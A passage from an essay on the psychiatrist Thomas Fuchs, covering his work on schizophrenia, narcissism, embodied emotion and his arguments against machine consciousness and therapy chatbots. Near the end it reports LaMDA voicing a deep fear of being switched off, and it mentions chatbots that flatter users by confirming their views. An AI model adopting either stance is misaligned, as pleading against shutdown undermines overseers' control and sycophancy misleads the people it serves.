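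The Heidelberg group also tried dance with autistic people, because they and people with schizophrenia have similar difficulties in social interaction. *We Dance and Find Each Other* (Hildebrandt, Koch and Fuchs, 2016) describes a randomised trial of a ten-week programme. Mastrominico, Fuchs and colleagues published another trial in 2018, on empathy in autistic adults, and found no significant difference between the dancers and the controls. Mutual incorporation should foster empathy, so the result did not support the theory either, although ten weeks is a short time to change how an adult relates to other people.

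### The EAWE interview, editorships and honours

Fuchs's criticism that symptom lists leave out what an illness is like led to more durable work. In 2017 the American psychologist Louis Sass, Fuchs and five colleagues published the Examination of Anomalous World Experience (EAWE), a long guided interview for research on schizophrenia and related conditions. The interviewer asks how the patient experiences space and objects, time, other people, language, the general atmosphere and life as a whole. A patient might report, for example, that a street looks like a stage set. The EAWE complements an older interview, the EASE, which covers changes in the experience of oneself. Fuchs and three colleagues published a German book on both in 2021. Such interviews don't solve the problem that Gutmann raised, since patients still have to find words for their experience, but they let researchers in different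 countries ask about the same things.

The EAWE appeared in *Psychopathology*, where Fuchs has been managing editor-in-chief. Since 2012 he has headed the research unit for the complete edition of Karl Jaspers's works at the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences, and in 2013 he became chairman of the German Society for Phenomenological Anthropology, Psychiatry and Psychotherapy.

According to Heidelberg University Hospital, Fuchs received the Egnér Prize in 2012, the award of the Protestant academy at Bad Herrenalb in 2013, and Heidelberg University's annual award for research, teaching and the support of young scholars in 2014. He received the Erich Fromm Prize in 2023.

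He still holds the chair in 2026, according to Suhrkamp's notice for his newest book, *The Insatiable Self / Das unersättliche Selbst*. He also still leads the section he took over when he came to Heidelberg. It now houses the research network ENACTING TRUST. Heidelberg University Hospital's *Sektion Phänomenologische Psychopathologie und Psychotherapie* announces a 2026 conference on the self in its social world, with De Jaegher and de Haan among the speakers.

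### Relational medicine, emotion and narcissism

In these years the focus of Fuchs's books shifted from the patient's body to relationships and then to society. *Psychiatrie als Beziehungsmedizin* (2023, "Psychiatry as relational medicine") bases a programme for psychiatry on the circular interactions between brain, body and environment described in his book on the brain. It treats mental illness as a disturbance in how someone relates to other people and to the world, and changes in the brain as part of that disturbance. A drug acts at one point in the circle, while a therapist or a new job acts at another. The scheme accommodates nearly every treatment, which is an advantage in a clinic, but it gives a doctor little guidance about where to begin with a particular patient.

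In *Verkörperte Gefühle* (2024, "Embodied emotions"), Fuchs argues that an emotion connects a person with a situation through the body, whereas people tend to picture feelings as states inside the mind. He calls the bodily sensations involved resonance. Someone who is ashamed feels hot and wants to shrink from view, and the gaze of others matters to them through these sensations. Suhrkamp's *Embodied Emotions / Verkörperte Gefühle* lists his examples as empathy, trust, shame, hatred and grief. He also argues that feelings pass between people from the start of life, so nobody begins as an isolated self who must then find a way to others. The theory suits shame and fear better than it suits a feeling such as a ten-year disappointment in one's brother, which is only occasionally felt in the chest.

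He wrote the third book, *Das unersättliche Selbst* ("The insatiable self"; Arnold and Fuchs, 2026), with Thomas Arnold, a philosopher at Heidelberg. They think narcissists lack a bodily sense of their own worth, which other people have without noticing, and look for a substitute in how others see them. They reject the popular idea that narcissists love themselves too much. In Ovid's myth, Narcissus falls in love with his reflection, but a reflection shows only the physical body, as others see it, and not the lived body. Admiration therefore never satisfies narcissists, and they need more of it.

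Arnold and Fuchs dislike the word "mirroring", which psychologists often use to describe how a good mother responds to her child, because mirrors are flat and cold. They trace self-worth to warmth, touch and being held. They also conclude that healthy narcissism doesn't exist, since they define narcissism as a failed way of relating to oneself.

Many narcissists seem content, which looks like a problem for the theory. Arnold and Fuchs accept this and say that the emptiness can guide someone's behaviour without becoming conscious. That is coherent, because a person can lack a feeling without noticing its absence. But if the emptiness can be unconscious, the claim is hard to test, since the main sign of the emptiness is the craving for admiration that it is supposed to explain.

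Arnold and Fuchs's claim that narcissists missed out on warmth as children is easier to check. Eddie Brummelman and colleagues followed 565 Dutch children from late childhood and reported in 2015 that narcissism increased in those whose parents overvalued them, seeing them as more special than other children. A lack of warmth did not predict narcissism, although warmth did predict ordinary self-esteem. This counts against the claim, but the children were at least seven and few would have had a personality disorder, so Arnold and Fuchs could still be right about the first years of life or about severe cases.

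Arnold and Fuchs extend the diagnosis to capitalism, which must keep creating new wants, and to social media, where people look for themselves in pictures they have staged. Fuchs also discussed this theme in an interview with the science magazine Spektrum. He thinks that life with social media sets off our psychological warning systems and that closeness to other people strengthens mental health. The headline includes the quotation "Nicht der Patient ist krank, sondern seine Welt" ("It is not the patient who is ill, but his world").

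That sentence fits all his clinical work as a description of how patients experience illness, but there is a rival explanation for why more people now receive a diagnosis. It was on the agenda when Fuchs debated with the sociologist Laura Wiesböck at phil.cologne, a philosophy festival in Cologne. In its announcement, *Digital Diagnoses*, the festival asks whether social media make people ill or whether people now diagnose life crises and unproductive phases as illnesses. Diagnoses would rise in either case, so a rise alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

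## From virtual reality to artificial intelligence, 1997 to 2026

Fuchs wrote about virtual reality long before he wrote about artificial intelligence. In 1997 he published the essay "Leibliche und virtuelle Realität" ("Bodily and virtual reality") in *Scheidewege*, a German yearbook of cultural criticism. According to Heidelberg University Hospital's list of his works, he later published essays there on clones and doubles (1999) and on cinema and the disappearance of reality (2001), as well as "Kosmos im Kopf?" ("A cosmos in the head?") in 2003.

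That last essay criticizes cerebrocentrism, the habit of treating the brain as if it were the whole person. In *Neuromythologien* (2006), Fuchs lists "Kosmos im Kopf", without the question mark, among the titles of brain books, and objects that prominent neuroscientists have made the brain into a new "metasubject" that thinks our thoughts and does our deeds. He later made almost the same objection to how people talk about computers.

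In *The virtual other*, Fuchs (2014) thinks we can empathize with people who are not bodily present, but at some risk. He distinguishes three kinds of empathy. When a friend sitting across from us is close to tears, we pick up her sadness from her face and voice. When we read a letter from her, we have to imagine her. When we read a novel, we feel for someone who never existed, and what Fuchs calls "as-if consciousness" keeps us aware that the person is fictional.

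He thinks media that simulate direct presence weaken this awareness, and that online communication makes our empathy with real people more like our empathy with fictional characters. For example, a man who exchanges messages for months with a woman he has never met may fall in love with a largely imagined version of her.

### *In Defence of the Human Being*

In the introduction to *In Defence of the Human Being* (German 2020, English 2021), Fuchs argues for addressing AI but doesn't recount how he came to the subject. He had already warned against merely defending subjective experience as a citadel, and here he adds that AI could soon make this defence useless. If the mind is a hidden inner space from which only signals reach the outside, a machine may one day send the same signals, and nobody could tell the difference. He asks when we will begin to credit Alexa or Siri with consciousness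 because they express feelings so convincingly. He therefore wants to show that a person is present in the body itself, and feels, perceives and acts with the whole body.

The order of his publications suggests that he got there by writing first about simulated places, then about real people met only on a screen, and then about a counterpart that may be nobody. In *Interview zu Verteidigung des Menschen* (2021), he also raises a practical worry, saying that people who think of themselves as blindly steered and hand their decisions to AI deprive themselves of the freedom they need to deal with the ecological crisis.

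The book collects ten essays, and the first compares human and artificial intelligence. In it, Fuchs attacks three assumptions he finds in popular authors such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls *Homo sapiens* an obsolete algorithm. The first is reductionist naturalism, the belief that natural science can fully explain the mind as a product of brain processes. The second is that organisms are machines controlled by genetic programs. Many biologists describe them this way, which makes it seem naive to say that a cat chases a mouse because it is hungry. The third is functionalism, the view that a mind consists in turning inputs into suitable outputs by rules, and that any suitable hardware could do this.

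Fuchs treats the three assumptions as linked, but one can accept the last without the others. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, thinks a computer with the right organization would be conscious and that physics cannot explain consciousness. An argument against Harari's picture of people as data therefore leaves open whether a machine could feel.

### *Understanding Sophia?*

In *Understanding Sophia?*, Fuchs (2022) rejects the emerging view among some engineers and philosophers that people can understand humanoid robots like Sophia and even share goals with them. Sophia, made by Hanson Robotics, displays about 60 emotional signals and has joked about the English weather on British television. The article appeared online in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

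He means understanding *someone*, which differs from understanding how a dishwasher works. When a woman on a ladder asks her friend for the hammer, he has to know what a hammer is, grasp what she wants and know how to hand it over. For Fuchs, understanding includes a feeling that her words make sense in this situation, and handing over the hammer is only the consequence. The friend also realizes that she is talking to him, and she takes him to be someone who can realize this. Such understanding requires two subjects, each aware of the other.

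People also feel for things that are not subjects. A robotic lawnmower that can't find its charging station easily arouses pity. Fuchs thinks such pity is kept in check by an "as-if consciousness", the awareness that we are only treating the machine as if it had feelings, and that this awareness fades as machines become more lifelike. The philosopher Susanne Schmetkamp had defended empathy with robots by comparing them to characters in novels. Fuchs replies that Anna Karenina would have feelings if she existed, whereas robots do exist and have none. The reply is neat, but it assumes that robots have no feelings, which he has not yet proved at this point.

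The British mathematician Alan Turing had anticipated such objections in 1950. In his test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer. Turing saw no reason to deny that the computer thinks if the judge cannot tell which is which. He answered the objection that the computer might not be conscious by arguing that we cannot check whether other people are conscious either, so anyone who demanded proof would be certain only of their own mind.

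Fuchs answers with conviviality, the shared form of life that lets us take others as conscious without inferring it. He borrows the term from the social critic Ivan Illich but gives it a new meaning. We are all born and grow, need air, food and warmth, sleep and wake, and die. Because of this common background, we understand a child's crying from the start, without first concluding that the child is probably conscious. We do much the same with a whimpering dog. A computer does not share this background, so a good performance gives us no comparable reason to take it for a subject.

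This describes everyday life well and shows that our trust in other minds does not rest on conversation alone. But how we come to believe that someone is conscious is a separate question from whether they are. Aliens might have rich inner lives and share almost nothing with us. Fuchs sees this problem, since he asks whether there could be sentient systems of a different kind, and he turns to biology to solve it.

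His biological argument starts from homeostasis, the balance of temperature, water, sugar and other things that a body must maintain to stay alive. An animal that has lost too much water has to register this and drink, and Fuchs thinks higher animals do so through thirst. Such feelings reflect how the animal's life is going, and all higher mental functions build on them. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas and the neurologist Antonio Damasio, and concludes that "without life there is no subjectivity". KIT, a technical university in Karlsruhe, used almost the same words as the title of its interview with him, which opened its podcast series on self-aware AI.

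The rest of the argument concerns autopoiesis, the self-production of living things, on which Fuchs had already built his account of the brain. A cat that eats mackerel turns it into its own body. Engineers, by contrast, make a robot's parts first and then assemble them according to a plan. The robot has no metabolism and only needs its batteries recharged from time to time. Because it can break but not die, nothing is at stake for it, and Fuchs concludes that it can feel neither pleasure nor suffering.

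In 2006 Josh Bongard and colleagues presented a four-legged robot with a model of its own body. After they damaged one of its legs, its program found a new way of walking. Fuchs objects that such a machine would have to be aware of itself before it could recognize the model as a model of itself.

Fuchs's argument is weakest where it moves from animals to everything else. He gives good reasons to think that animal feeling grew out of the regulation of life, but they don't show that feeling can arise only in that way. Bacteria also keep themselves alive, and he does not claim that they feel thirst, so life alone is not enough. A functionalist will suspect that what bacteria lack is a kind of information processing, which a machine could have. Fuchs replies, as in *Ecology of the Brain*, that the nervous system and the body regulate each other so closely that nobody can separate the processing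 from the flesh. That may be true of animals, but it leaves open whether something else could produce feeling.

### Dennett, and robots with something to lose

The American philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a locked room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. People outside think he speaks Chinese, although he understands none of it, and Searle thought that a computer running a program likewise understands nothing. Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known functionalists, replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system and develops as simple competences accumulate. A laptop can beat you at chess, for example, even though its processor has no knowledge of chess.

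Fuchs answers that adding more simple parts will not produce comprehension. A thermostat already feeds its own state back into its operation, yet nobody thinks that a refrigerator feels too warm. He accuses Dennett of simply defining comprehension as good performance. The accusation has some merit, but the refrigerator example proves little, because a single nerve cell understands nothing either, and a person with billions of them does. Fuchs needs his argument about life to explain why combining simple parts produces comprehension in people but not in machines.

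In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio tried to build on the same biology by proposing robots with soft tissues full of sensors, which would have to keep their own bodies within safe limits. Such a robot would have something to lose, and they hoped that this "elementary concern" would give meaning to the information it processes. Fuchs answers in a footnote that these are only projects, and that Man and Damasio themselves wonder whether real feeling requires the wet chemistry of cells.

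That reply is too weak to support his claim that machines cannot feel *in principle*, because something nobody has built may still be possible. His distinction between growing and assembling would give him a better reply, since a robot that protects its soft skin still does not make the skin. But that reply rules out feeling only in assembled machines, not in everything a laboratory might produce. Fuchs grants that people might one day provide the conditions in which new life organizes itself, and he says that such life would no longer be artificial.

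### What has dated since 2022

Fuchs wrote in 2022 that no AI system had passed the Turing test. He said such systems failed on questions that take common sense, such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York, or whether a budgie had ancestors that were alive in 1750. He also thought they could not cope with irony and metaphor. None of this is true any more. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

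Fuchs's main argument still holds because it did not depend on these failures. He expected that a program with enough training might simulate an understanding of context, but he wrote that even a perfect simulation would leave nobody there to understand us. One supporting idea, that the programs failed partly because they lacked the background of a bodily life and childhood, is weaker because programs without either have since learned most of this common sense from text.

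In 2023, Fuchs, the philosopher Christoph Durt and the cognitive scientist Tom Froese argued that much of the meaning of words lies in common patterns of use, and that a language model can capture these patterns without having a mind. Durt and Fuchs also wrote a chapter on the subject for *Phenomenologies of the Digital Age* (2024). Their account is sensible, but it implies that much of what people learn through their bodies also gets into what they write.

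### Therapy chatbots

Fuchs uses the term "digital animism" for treating machines as if they were alive and had feelings and intentions. He discusses the danger mainly in therapy. Patients often transfer feelings from earlier relationships to their therapist, for instance by expecting her to be as impatient as their father was. A therapist can notice this and help the patient see it, but if a patient projects the same feelings onto a chatbot, nobody is there to notice. Fuchs accepts that the conversation can be pleasant and supportive for a while, but he thinks the patient remains alone.

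His main evidence is a survey of 36,070 users of Woebot, a chatbot that offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Alison Darcy and colleagues reported in 2021 that the users' bond with Woebot was similar to that between patients and human therapists. The users agreed with statements such as "I believe Woebot likes me" even though they knew it was not a person. Darcy had founded the company behind Woebot, and most of her co-authors worked there, so they had an interest in this result.

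Darcy and colleagues also took these sentences from a standard questionnaire on the relationship between patient and therapist and put in Woebot's name, so the wording was not the users' own. Someone who ticks "very often" next to a sentence about being liked may only mean that the program has a friendly tone. The survey therefore shows how readily people apply the language of human relationships to a chatbot, but not how many believed that anyone was there.

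Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College have since tested whether such programs help. They gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot based on generative AI, while 104 others waited. They reported in 2025 that after four weeks the users' symptoms had improved more than the waiting group's. The users also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

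Such scores are evidence that a chatbot can relieve symptoms, but they don't show whether it understood the patients, which Fuchs denies. A good self-help book also relieves depression in some readers without understanding them. The comparison group only waited, as in the Heidelberg movement trial, so the result cannot show how much the apparent relationship contributed.

Two of Fuchs's other claims are easier to test. He fears that people who confide in machines will miss out on contact with other people. To test this, researchers would have to follow users for much longer than four weeks and record whom they talk to as well as how they feel. He also says that no machine can see through the contrasts between what patients say and what they do. This claim is risky because a program with months of stored messages can easily point out such a contrast. Fuchs would call this simulated insight,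 but the patient might still learn something from it.

He ends the article with three demands. Writers and engineers should choose words that keep the difference clear, such as "simulated intentionality" for what a robot displays. AI systems must be recognizable as such and must not systematically pretend to be conscious or alive. Fuchs would therefore keep them from using phrases like "I care" or "I'm sad", above all with children and with old people who can no longer tell the difference. Finally, people should cultivate their embodied relationships rather than increasingly replace them with virtual ones.

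Woebot's users knew they were talking to a chatbot, so a label alone seems to achieve little. This supports the stricter rule about emotional phrases. One can accept that rule without sharing Fuchs's views on biology, because a company that doesn't know whether its chatbot has feelings should not make it claim to have them. But someone who is unsure would also object to making the chatbot deny all feelings, while Fuchs would not.

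### The Erich Fromm lecture and after

In *Verkörperung und Beziehung*, the lecture he gave when he received the Erich Fromm Prize in Stuttgart on 18 March, Fuchs (2023) asks why people want conscious machines. He thinks modern Western people have lost the God whose children they believed they were, and feel alone in the universe. They compensate by seeking knowledge and power, and now hope to create an intelligent being themselves. They want it to mirror their greatness, but also to be a companion. But the more they admire the machine, the more ashamed they are of their mortal bodies. Fuchs calls this swing between grandeur and self-contempt a collective narcissism, and he returned to narcissism in the 2026 book with Arnold.

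One of his examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 asked the company's language model LaMDA what it was afraid of. The program produced a reply about a very deep fear of being switched off. Lemoine came to believe that it was conscious and tried to protect it. Fuchs finds the reply unsurprising, because LaMDA calculates probable words and had access to science fiction, where computers with this fear are a cliché. He adds that only a being that can die can feel fear.

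The point about science fiction is the better of the two, because LaMDA's words were poor evidence of consciousness on any theory of it. But the diagnosis of narcissism fits Lemoine badly. He risked and lost his job for what he took to be another person, which looks more like misplaced sympathy than vanity. The image of the mirror better fits chatbots that always confirm what their users think, a fault that AI companies call sycophancy and try to reduce.

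Fuchs also said in the lecture that AI could only do narrow calculating tasks and so was not superior to people. ChatGPT was already writing essays and computer code then, and its successors do far more. His remedy, which does not depend on this claim, is a "humanism of embodiment", in which people accept that they are mortal, meet each other in person and see themselves as related to everything alive. His idea of conviviality now includes kinship with plants as well as animals, and he derives from it a responsibility for the earth that only humans can take on.

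Fuchs published a version of the lecture that May in the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*, and Spanish and Italian translations followed. In a talk at the Paulus Akademie in Zurich in March 2024, he again criticized the functionalist idea that a mind's processes could run on any carrier. According to Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg, he lectured on "Digital animism: how we deal with artificial agents" on 15 December 2025, in a university series on humans, algorithms and the question of who owns the future.
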